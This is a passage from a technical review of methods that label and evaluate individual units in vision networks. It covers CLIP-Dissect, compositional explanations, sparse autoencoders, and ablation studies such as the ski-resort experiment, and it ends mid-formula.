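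Both guarantees start from a given collection of pictures. Yan and colleagues assume that the probe pictures come from the population of interest, and Anani and colleagues allow for a bounded number of edits. Neither guarantee covers replacing ADE20k with Pascal. If a collection contains no pool tables, resampling it cannot reveal that a unit responds to them.

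## How can units be named without a hand-labelled list of concepts?

Network dissection can only use names from its list of outlined concepts, so it can miss even an obvious name. In the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, each unit computes the score of one class, so the correct label for the "sea lion" unit is "sea lion". But Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect* that Broden lacks the ImageNet class names, so network dissection cannot label these units correctly.

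Later methods avoid the outlines. Most take their words from models trained on images and text, and a few combine simpler labels into new descriptions.

### Captioning a unit's strongest responses

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which names units by captioning. It takes the pictures that activate a unit most, masks everything outside the active regions, and writes a phrase describing what is left. It learned from more than 50,000 descriptions that people wrote for the units of several known networks. According to *DeViL* (2023), those people saw the top 15 masked pictures for each unit. MILAN therefore still depends on human labelling, but people label example units once rather than outlining every concept.

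Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, summarise how MILAN chooses a description *d* for a unit whose masked pictures are $E_k$. It looks for the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E_k)-\log p(d)$$

A captioning network estimates the first term, the probability of the phrase given the pictures. A small language model trained only on the written descriptions estimates the second, the probability that a person would use the phrase regardless of the unit. Subtracting the second term penalises phrases such as "objects" that fit almost everything.

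The penalty is often too weak. Oikarinen and Weng found that MILAN described a bus unit as "vehicles" and gave other units descriptions that were both vague and wrong. A version trained only on units from scene classifiers did poorly on the spider units of an ImageNet network, so MILAN's vocabulary depends on which units people described for its training.

### Matching activations to text

CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng's own method, needs no descriptions of units. It uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers and is trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists. The user supplies any collection of pictures and any list of words, such as the 20,000 most common English words, and can add words without any labelling.

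The method has three steps:

1. CLIP computes the similarity of every picture to every word. For each picture *x*, a softmax (which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1) converts the similarities into $p(t\mid x)$, the probability that word *t* describes the picture.
2. The network under study processes the same pictures, and the method averages each unit's activation map down to one number per picture.
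3. For each unit *k*, the method picks the word with the highest score, using a function called SoftWPMI:

$$s(t,k)=\sum_x\log\big(1+m_k(x)\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\big)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

The weight $m_k(x)$ measures how certain it is that picture *x* is one of the unit's typical pictures. Oikarinen and Weng set it to 0.998 for the most activating picture, decrease it linearly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to 0 for the rest. A picture with weight 0 adds log 1 = 0 to the sum, so only the top 100 count. The term $p(t)$ is the probability that *t* describes a unit's typical pictures, averaged over all units in the layer. They set λ = 1, so the score measures how much better a word fits this unit than it fits the average unit.

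Here is an invented example with one unit, four pictures and three words. Only the top two pictures get a weight.

| Picture | Unit's mean activation | Weight | "outdoors" | "snow" | "kitchen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski slope | 5.0 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Snowy roof | 4.0 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Beach | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Kitchen | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

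For "outdoors", the ski slope contributes 1 + 0.998 × (0.50 − 1) = 0.501 and the roof 0.515, and their product is 0.258. The same calculation gives 0.189 for "snow" and 0.007 for "kitchen". Based on these products alone, the unit would be labelled "outdoors". But suppose many units in the layer respond to outdoor scenes, so that the layer's average is 0.20 for "outdoors" and 0.05 for each of the other words. The scores are then log(0.258/0.20) = 0.25 for "outdoors", log(0.189/0.05) = 1.33 for "snow" and about −2.0 for "kitchen", so the unit is labelled "snow".

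The choice of scoring function makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the last layer of a ResNet-50, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the word list. SoftWPMI gave 95% of the units exactly the right name when the probe pictures came from ImageNet. Plain cosine similarity between a unit's activations and a word's similarities did so for 16%, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the unit. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the units in a Places365 network correctly and network dissection named 44%, when both used Broden's pictures and concepts. CLIP-Dissect took under four minutes for five layers of ResNet-50, while network dissection took more than four hours.

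CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name a concept that appears in none of the probe pictures. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, has no dogs or birds. Using its pictures, the method still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units, though it got the rest, more than 60%, wrong. For example, it correctly identified a unit for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. An IoU would be zero here, but CLIP's similarities come in degrees, so a picture of a dolphin against blue water scores slightly higher for "heron" than a picture of a sofa does.

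Last-layer units are easy to name because each is trained to detect a named class. Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units themselves and found a good match for 65.5%. Unlike network dissection, their method averages the activation map and so discards where in the picture a unit responded, which they say makes colours, textures and other small patterns harder to identify.

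### Ranking concepts by how well a unit separates them

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) introduces INVERT, which treats a unit as a detector and finds the concept it detects best. INVERT measures detection by AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept activates the unit more than a random picture without it. Suppose two snow pictures activate a unit at 5 and 2, and three other pictures activate it at 3, 1 and 0. The snow picture has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC for "snow" is 0.83. A useless label has an AUC of about 0.5.

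INVERT doesn't require an activation threshold, and labels for whole images are enough. It can also join concepts with logical operators, such as "snow AND NOT mountain", to express concepts that no single label covers. All its words still come from the dataset's labels.

Concept induction also builds logical descriptions, but it uses a concept hierarchy, a catalogue that records, for example, that a chalet is a house and a house is a building. The user divides labelled pictures into those that activate the unit strongly and those that don't. A reasoning program then searches for a logical description, called a class expression, that covers the first group and excludes the second. If the activating pictures are labelled "chalet", "barn" and "church", the program can return "building" even though no picture has that label. The method can therefore find more general names than the labels provide,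 but it can't name something that the labels leave out entirely.

### Writing a description, then testing it

Describe-and-Dissect, from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), names a unit in three steps. First, it adds crops of the probe pictures, so that small details also appear on their own. It then captions the pictures and crops that activate the unit most, and a GPT language model condenses the captions into a few candidate labels. Finally, an image generator draws pictures of each candidate, and the method keeps the label whose pictures activate the unit best. It labelled one unit "swimming shark", which is more specific than a list of single words allows.

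MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) gives the language model more freedom. The model chooses among tools that look up a unit's most activating pictures, generate new ones or edit existing ones, and then writes its description. If a unit responds to a photograph of a skier on snow, for example, the model could remove the skier and measure the activation again. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) objects that such agents are complex and hard to interpret themselves.

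Their alternative, LINE, starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, a small language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model then proposes one more general concept based on the top three, and the concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label. For one unit, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and LINE arrived at "weightlifting".

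The loop shows how much a fixed vocabulary loses, at least for units in deep layers. On average, the language model's proposals beat the ImageNet class names for 25% of the units. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the search may follow only one of the concepts that a polysemantic unit responds to. They add that it needs an image generator able to draw the relevant concepts, which is a problem for medical scans and satellite pictures.

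### Does the unit respond to pictures of its label?

Hidden units have no class name to check a label against. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests a label by using an image generator to make pictures of what it describes. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the unit's activations on the two sets are compared using AUC and mean activation difference (MAD). AUC here is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control picture. MAD is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

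They first tried the test on last-layer units. Correct class names scored an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 and random ones between 0.44 and 0.49, so the test can tell a right label from an arbitrary one. They then compared three methods on 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each network. The results for the CNNs were:

| Network and training set | MILAN (AUC / MAD) | CLIP-Dissect (AUC / MAD) | INVERT (AUC / MAD) |
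|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

INVERT comes first or ties on AUC, and CLIP-Dissect comes first on MAD. Kopf and colleagues warn that the AUC result may favour INVERT, because it chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN scores close to chance. The image generator may partly explain this, since it has trouble drawing MILAN phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", even when they are accurate. FALCON, another method that uses CLIP, also scored near chance when Kopf and colleagues added it to a comparison across the layers of ResNet18. All the methods did worse in the lower layers.

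### Testing the tests

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* examines whether scores like these can detect a bad label. It tests 18 metrics, each of which compares a unit's activation on each picture with whether the concept is present. The missing labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a label that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which imitates a label that is too general. A sound metric should score the altered labels lower, and to pass, its score must drop by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

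Only five metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). In the missing labels test, the form of AUC that INVERT and CoSy use dropped for only 53% of units, and MAD for 60%. Rare concepts cause the problem. Suppose two pictures in a thousand show dogs and a unit responds to exactly those. Deleting one of the two dog labels leaves one labelled picture and 999 others, one of which also shows a dog. The unit still responds more strongly to the labelled picture than to 998 of the others, and has an even chance of doing so for the unlabelled dog. The AUC therefore falls only from 1 to 0.9995, whereas the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

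Incomplete image labels are hard to avoid with generated pictures. The prompt guarantees that the generated pictures contain the concept, but nobody has checked which control photographs also contain it. A high CoSy score is therefore good evidence that the unit responds to what the unit's label describes, but weak evidence that the label covers everything the unit responds to.

Bau and colleagues asked people whether a label fits the pictures that activate a unit most. This method has the opposite weakness. It failed the extra labels test completely, because a label that is too broad fits those pictures as well as the correct label does.

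### Which method does best now?

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared four methods on CoSy, and LINE scored best, with an average AUC of 0.95 over six networks, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. However, LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the unit, which is nearly what CoSy measures, and both use the same image generator. With a different generator, LINE's scores dropped but were still the highest. The size of the lead is less certain, because INVERT scores 0.88 on an ImageNet ResNet50 in this comparison and 0.96 in the original CoSy comparison.

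To answer the charge of circularity, they added a test that uses no generated pictures. It measures the correlation between a unit's activations and the similarity that SigLIP, a model like CLIP, finds between each picture and the label. LINE came first again, averaging 0.047 against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for the other two, but a bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on two of the six networks, both of them transformers, a newer design than CNNs. On the four CNNs alone, Describe-and-Dissect is slightly ahead, at 0.058 against 0.056. All these correlations are close to zero, so the labels predict little of how a unit's activation varies from picture to picture, although SigLIP may be part of the reason.

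A different method, Linear Explanations, produced the best labels when people did the judging. It describes a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", and it beat Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, among others. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used raters to estimate the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept over a whole dataset. Having three people check every picture would have cost about $600 per label. The researchers instead mostly showed pictures likely to affect the result, corrected for that selection, and combined the answers with a rule that allows for mistakes (raters were wrong about 13% of the time). This cut the cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

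LINE is newer than that study, and its main comparison leaves out Linear Explanations, so neither result shows which of the two is better. The researchers who ran these tests had also worked on methods being tested. Zaigrajew and colleagues developed LINE, Oikarinen and Weng developed Linear Explanations, and several of the researchers behind CoSy had worked on INVERT. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a comparison by researchers with no method of their own in it would be more convincing.

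### Changing the label by changing the pictures

All these methods depend on the probe pictures, and small changes to them can change a label. Srivastava and colleagues added random noise, too faint to notice, to every probe picture and labelled the units of a VGG-16 scene classifier again. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), network dissection changed its label for 6% of the units in the last convolutional layer, and MILAN changed its description for 29%. At 0.05, the figures were 18% and 42%. Lower layers were more stable. The figures for MILAN depend on how the researchers distinguished a rewording from a new meaning, which they did by judging 500 pairs of descriptions.

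Deliberate changes work far better than noise. To turn a unit's label from concept *c* into a target concept *t*, an attacker alters each chosen picture *x* by a small amount δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \bar a_{k,c}(x+\delta)-\bar a_{k,t}(x+\delta)\quad\text{with}\quad |\delta|\le\epsilon\ \text{at every pixel}$$

where $\bar a_{k,c}$ is the unit's average activation over the pixels that show *c*. This weakens the unit's response to the old concept and strengthens its response to the new one. In one case, Srivastava and colleagues altered 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 pictures by at most 3 steps on the usual 255-step colour scale, and network dissection relabelled a bus unit "bed", with an IoU of 0.17. With changes of up to 4 steps in fewer than 10% of the pictures, they changed the labels of 96% of the units they attacked in that layer. They could also choose the new label for 49% of them.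 Colour and texture labels were harder to change than object labels.

The attack leaves the network unchanged, so it matters most when someone else supplies the pictures. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who is looking for units that respond to skin colour but must use probe pictures from the company under audit. Checking the classifier's accuracy on those pictures would reveal little, because accuracy fell by less than 2% in their test with MILAN.

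They propose no defence. An auditor who collects the pictures independently would prevent tampering, but the labels would still be sensitive to noise. The sets of candidate labels that Yan and colleagues compute would probably help with noise, because a unit whose two best concepts score almost the same would get both. These sets would not protect against an attacker, because altered pictures are no longer a random sample.

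## Are single units the right pieces to examine?

The labelling methods described so far look for a name that fits each unit on its own. This makes sense only if a network represents concepts in separate units. If each concept is spread over many units, the name of a single unit may describe fragments of several concepts, or a coincidence.

Bau and colleagues framed the issue in 2017 as a choice between two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in a layer, meaning weighted combinations of its units, match recognisable concepts. Random combinations of units should then match about as many concepts as single units do. The second is that such matches are unusual, and that they appear in single units because training aligns concepts with units. The first hypothesis was the default at the time because Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that single units in high layers were no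 different from random combinations of them.

### Rotating a layer

To decide between the hypotheses, Bau and colleagues examined random mixtures of the 256 units in conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. At each position in a picture, the layer produces a list of 256 activations, $f(x)$. They multiplied this list by a random rotation matrix $Q$, treated each entry of the result as a new unit, and counted the concepts that the new units matched.

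A rotation mixes the numbers without losing any information. Suppose a layer has only a snow unit and a tree unit, and

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\-0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation $Q$ turns the activations (5, 0) at a snowy position into (4, −3), and the activations (0, 5) at a position on a tree into (3, 4). The first new unit responds to snow and trees almost equally, so neither name fits it well. But multiplying (4, −3) by the transpose $Q^T$ gives (5, 0) again. If $g$ stands for all the later layers and $r=Qf(x)$, then $g(Q^T r)$ always equals $g(f(x))$, so a network that uses the rotated layer can make exactly the same predictions.

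The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried smaller rotations, and the number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew. The mixing is mild in the two-unit example, where the second new unit still separates trees from snow. But with 256 units, each new unit combines all the old ones, typically with weights of about 1/16, so a single concept rarely stands out.

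This result is good evidence against the first hypothesis, at least for this layer. If most directions matched concepts, the rotation would have changed which concepts appeared but not how many. The result also proves that accuracy doesn't require interpretable units, though this follows from the algebra and would hold for any network.

The experiment compares single units only with random directions, so it does not establish that single units are the best directions to examine. A deliberate search might find directions that match concepts better than either. The experiment also does not explain why training favours single units. One plausible reason is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, and so treats units differently from mixtures of them.

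A second piece of evidence comes from batch normalisation, a training aid that rescales each unit's activations so that they have a similar average and spread. Adding it to AlexNet raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that it "whitens" the activations, evening out differences in scale, so that training can easily rotate a layer's directions. The effect would then resemble that of their random rotation.

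They call this an intuition and did not test it. Strict whitening also removes correlations between units, which batch normalisation doesn't do. The effect can't be overwhelming, since ResNet-152 uses batch normalisation and still had the most unique detectors of the networks they compared. Repeating the training from new random weights gave similar numbers of detectors, while removing dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

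### Concepts spread over several units

*Net2Vec* (2018) carries out the kind of deliberate search that the rotation experiment left out. For each concept, it uses labelled pictures to learn a weight for every unit in a layer, so that the weighted combination picks out the concept as well as possible. The weights form a concept direction. In its simplest form, the combination gives each position the score

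$$s_c=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of unit *k* at that position and $w_{c,k}$ is its weight for concept *c*. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

In most cases a concept needed several units, and the learned combinations represented concepts better than the best single unit did. Many units also contributed to more than one concept. *Net2Vec* argues that looking only at each unit's strongest responses had favoured cases that are easy to interpret but not typical of the layer.

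Combinations should have some advantage, because using one unit alone is among their options and they have hundreds of weights to adjust. Their more serious weakness is that they depend on the labelled pictures used to learn them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that two datasets can give almost unrelated directions for the same concept. *Net2Vec* makes a strong case that single units don't fully describe how a layer represents concepts, but a learned direction isn't automatically a stable replacement.

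The two results are compatible, because a unit can match a concept much better than a random direction does and still be only one of several units that represent it.

### Three features in two units

A network may have too few units for each concept to have its own. Under the superposition hypothesis, it represents more features than it has units by overlapping the features. A feature here is any pattern the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.

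An invented layer with two units shows how three features can share them. Snow activates only unit 1, a wheel activates only unit 2, and a hedge activates both. The next layer can tell the three apart with simple sums, if it replaces negative results with zero:

| What is at the position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Snow score (unit 1 − unit 2) | Wheel score (unit 2 − unit 1) | Hedge score (unit 1 + unit 2 − 4) |
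|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hedge | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Snow and wheel | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first three rows are correct, but in the last row the network mistakes a wheel in the snow for a hedge. The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If snow and wheels each appear independently at 1% of positions, they appear together at one position in 10,000, so the network may gain more from the third feature than it loses through the error.

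Both units in this layer are polysemantic. If snow and hedges cover equal areas, unit 1 has an IoU of 0.5 with each, and network dissection names it after whichever scores slightly higher in the probe dataset. No single unit represents hedges, although the sum of the two units does.

Units can be polysemantic without superposition, and the LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In one, the features lie at right angles to each other but don't line up with the units. The rotated AlexNet layer illustrates this case, since it represents no more features than it did before the rotation, yet most of its new units match no concept. The other two cases are features that no linear combination of units captures and representations that are not made of separate features at all.

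The remedy depends on the cause. If the features are only rotated, a layer of 256 units needs no more than 256 new directions. With superposition, the layer needs more directions than units, and separating the features depends on assumptions about how rarely each one occurs.

### Describing a unit with a formula

One way to deal with polysemantic units is to keep them and write longer descriptions. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaces the single label of network dissection with a logical formula that joins concepts using AND, OR and NOT. In the example above, "snow OR hedge" would describe unit 1 exactly.

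There are too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step. The search first computes the IoU of each individual concept with the unit's strongest activations and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of the ten with every concept on the list, scores the new formulas, and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

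They illustrate the method with a unit whose formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". To see how such a formula can emerge, take an invented example in which the unit is active on 10 pixels, of which 5 show water, 3 show a river and 2 show something else. Water covers 20 pixels in total, and rivers cover 10 others. The IoU is 5/25 = 0.20 for "water" and 3/17 = 0.18 for "river". Joining them with OR gives an overlap of 8 pixels and a union of 32, so the IoU rises to 0.25. If 16 of the 30 water and river pixels are blue, and the unit is inactive on all 16, excluding blue reduces the union to 16 pixels and raises the IoU to 0.50.

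Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, with 1,105 concepts to choose from. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula, which includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football fields, has an IoU of 0.17, so the unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general.

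They also inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination, while the other 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as several kinds of tower. Another 28 responded to a visual pattern that isn't obvious from the words. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit for vertical rails, which have no label in the dataset. The remaining 10 responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

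The rails example shows that a list of unrelated words doesn't prove a unit is polysemantic, because the vocabulary may lack a word for the one concept the unit detects. Only a person who looks at the pictures can tell which is the case. The higher IoU is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a longer formula has more ways to fit. Even with ten concepts, the overlap averages only a tenth of the combined area.

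Beam search can also miss the best formula. Suppose a unit responds to white walls. "White" and "wall" each cover much more than the unit's active area, so neither may be among the ten best single concepts. The search would then never try "white AND wall". In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a search that always finds the allowed formula with the highest IoU. They found that when the dataset's concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available.

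Checking every formula in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. La Rosa and Gilpin avoid most of this work by separating pixels that have one label from pixels that have several. They calculate exactly how a logical operator changes the overlap for pixels with one label, and calculate upper and lower limits for the others. These limits let the search rule out formulas that can't beat the best one found so far. The formula it finds is optimal only for the given concepts, pictures and maximum formula length.

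The vocabulary is easier to extend. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model instead of human outlines to mark the concepts in the images. Users can add or remove concepts after seeing the first formulas, and the software redraws only the affected masks. It can also mix broad and narrow concepts, or choose the level of detail that best fits a unit.

### What the weaker activations respond to

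These formulas still describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends the method to the rest. It sorts each unit's non-zero activations into five groups, from weakest to strongest, and searches for a formula of up to three concepts for each group.

This made the search much longer, so they first estimated the highest IoU that each formula could reach and skipped those that couldn't be the best match. On average, the original search calculated the exact IoU of 39,656 formulas per unit, and the new one calculated 129. The time per unit fell from more than an hour to less than two minutes.

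In the last layer of a ResNet-18, the weakest activations usually had formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". The same few formulas recurred across many units, and untrained networks produced them for all five activation groups. La Rosa and colleagues therefore treat them as default labels, which the search returns when it finds nothing specific. Among 128 units, 93% had a default label for the weakest group, 37% for the second weakest, 1% for the third and none for the two strongest.

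The default labels had the highest scores. The average IoU was 0.27 for the weakest group and 0.09 for the strongest, presumably because weak activations and common colours both cover large areas and so overlap a lot by chance. A label can therefore have a high IoU and still be uninformative, as the comparison with an untrained network showed.

Above the default range, stronger activations tended to match more specific concepts. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation increased. Weaker activations often fell on the surroundings of the object that caused the strongest ones. Other units matched unrelated concepts at different strengths, such as unit 368, which matched windmills, closets and amusement parks.

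La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of the units they inspected to be polysemantic over the full range of activations. This is much higher than Mu and Andreas's 31%, but their standard was also stricter, because they counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels of all its groups were related. Both figures rest on the researchers' own judgement, and La Rosa and colleagues say theirs is only an indication.

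### Replacing the units with learned directions

A formula for a polysemantic unit lists the things the unit may have responded to, but it doesn't show which of them is present in a given picture. Dictionary learning is meant to solve this by replacing the units with a new set of directions, each of which ideally represents one feature. Unlike *Net2Vec*, it does not need labelled concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary. It converts the layer's activations $a$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

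$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ea+b),\qquad \hat a=Dz$$

In a common version, training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each column of $D$ is a direction in the original layer, and $z_j$ measures how strongly that direction is active. The list can have many more entries than the layer has units, so in principle it can separate features in superposition.

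In the two-unit example, the dictionary should contain three directions, one each for snow, wheels and hedges. The activations (4, 4) can be rebuilt either from the hedge direction alone or from the snow and wheel directions together. If all directions have the same length, the second term is smaller for the hedge. Choosing the hedge is right when hedges are common and wheels in the snow are rare, but it repeats the network's mistake when the picture does show a wheel in the snow.

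Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find learned directions easier to understand than single units. They studied ResNet50 and VGG16, two CNNs trained on ImageNet. They found the directions with CRAFT, which factorises a matrix of activations, rather than with a sparse autoencoder. They chose 80 units from each network. For each unit, they collected the 300 pictures that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those pictures, and selected the direction that was most often the strongest.

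Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine contrasting pictures. They then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, contrasting pictures matched by subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
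| VGG16, contrasting pictures matched by subject | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments address a flaw in the original test. If all the activating pictures show fish and the contrasting ones show dogs, a participant can choose the new picture of a fish without noticing the pattern that activates the unit. Colin and colleagues therefore looked for contrasting pictures of the same or similar subjects, though they say this only partly solved the problem. People still understood the learned directions better than single units, and they understood directions from deeper layers better than those from earlier ones. How well they understood single units was not reliably related to depth.

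A direction could be easy to recognise but irrelevant to the classifier, so the researchers also estimated how sensitive the class score was to each direction. In ResNet50, the directions mattered about as much as the units they replaced, and in VGG16 they mattered slightly more.

The experiments provide good evidence for learned directions, but the gain is moderate, between 4 and 9 percentage points. People also did far better than chance with single units, which fits the finding that units are not arbitrary directions. The comparison may favour the directions a little, because the researchers chose the most prominent of ten directions but did not select among units. They also learned a separate set of directions for each unit, from the pictures that activated it. Colin and colleagues leave open whether directions learned from all of a layer's activations would do as well.

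They did not use sparse autoencoders because an autoencoder can learn directions with negative entries, although no unit can have a negative activation after ReLU, and because its results are sensitive to training settings. Fel and colleagues (2025) report in *Archetypal SAE* that even autoencoders trained in the same way on similar data can produce very different dictionaries. Two researchers could then explain the same network differently.

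To make the dictionary more stable, Fel and colleagues require every direction to be a weighted average of activations that the network produced. This also keeps the dictionary close to the data. However, stability doesn't show that the directions match concepts, or that the network uses them.

### Do larger networks have clearer units?

The choice between units and directions also affects comparisons between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used a similar picture-matching test to compare single units in a range of vision models and, as Colin and colleagues report, concluded that increasing a model's scale does not make it more interpretable. A later automated version of the test showed that most models have many interpretable units and differ mainly in how many very unclear units they have.

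This is consistent with Bau and colleagues' finding that large networks have more unique detectors. Zimmermann and colleagues tested how clear the average unit is, and a wide layer can match more concepts even if its average unit is no clearer.

Colin and colleagues suspect that tests of single units unfairly disadvantage some networks. With single units, people did about equally well on ResNet50 (76.2%) and VGG16 (77.1%). With learned directions, they did better on ResNet50 (85.1%) than on VGG16 (81.5%), probably because ResNet50 spreads its features over more units. On a scale from 0 (the directions weigh all units equally) to 1 (every learned direction coincides with a single unit), ResNet50 scored 0.40 and VGG16 scored 0.45.

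This result weakens rankings based on single units, but it doesn't show that larger networks are more interpretable. ResNet50 has more layers than VGG16 and is more accurate, but it has far fewer weights (about 26 million against 138 million). Testing whether size improves interpretability would require applying learned directions to networks of the same design in several sizes.

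## Do the units that match concepts cause the decision?

A unit labelled "snow" tends to be active where a picture shows snow. This correlation does not show how the rest of the network uses the unit's output. The later layers might give that output almost no weight and recognise ski resorts by their chalets instead. The unit would still have the same label and IoU, but explaining the prediction by the snow would be wrong.

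To test whether a unit helps cause the decision, researchers ablate it by setting its output to zero at every position. They leave the rest of the network unchanged and run the same pictures again. If the network now recognises fewer ski resorts, the unit helped it recognise that class.

### The ski-resort experiment

In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied this test to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which they had already labelled by network dissection. For each class, such as ski resort, they measured the network's balanced accuracy at telling that class from all other scenes. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

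They first removed one unit at a time and ranked the units by how much accuracy fell on the training pictures. They then removed groups of units, without retraining, and measured accuracy on pictures not used in training. Testing on separate pictures guards against units that rank highly only by luck. The top four units for "ski resort" were the snow, mountain, house and tree units.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
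|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The fall in balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5% is larger than it looks. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the share of ski resorts it recognises drops from about 63% to about 7%.

The 20 units also matter to other classes. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. This is an average over 365 classes, whose drops add up to about 256 points. Ski resorts account for about 56 of these, so the other classes together lost about 200. One would expect this if the units detect things like snow and trees, which appear in many kinds of scene.

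The other classes showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points on average. Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detectors break the recognition of a scene into simpler sub-problems.

This is strong evidence that each class depends on a small group of units, but weaker evidence that it depends on the concepts those units are labeled with. The researchers chose the 20 units for the damage their removal caused, not for their labels. Removing a unit also removes its responses to things other than the concept it is labeled with, so ablation doesn't show which part of the unit's output the network used.

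Units that ranked among the four most important for many classes matched their concepts more closely than units that were important to one class or none, which gives the labels some support.

### The dispute over selective units

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had used ablation to argue almost the opposite. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

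$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

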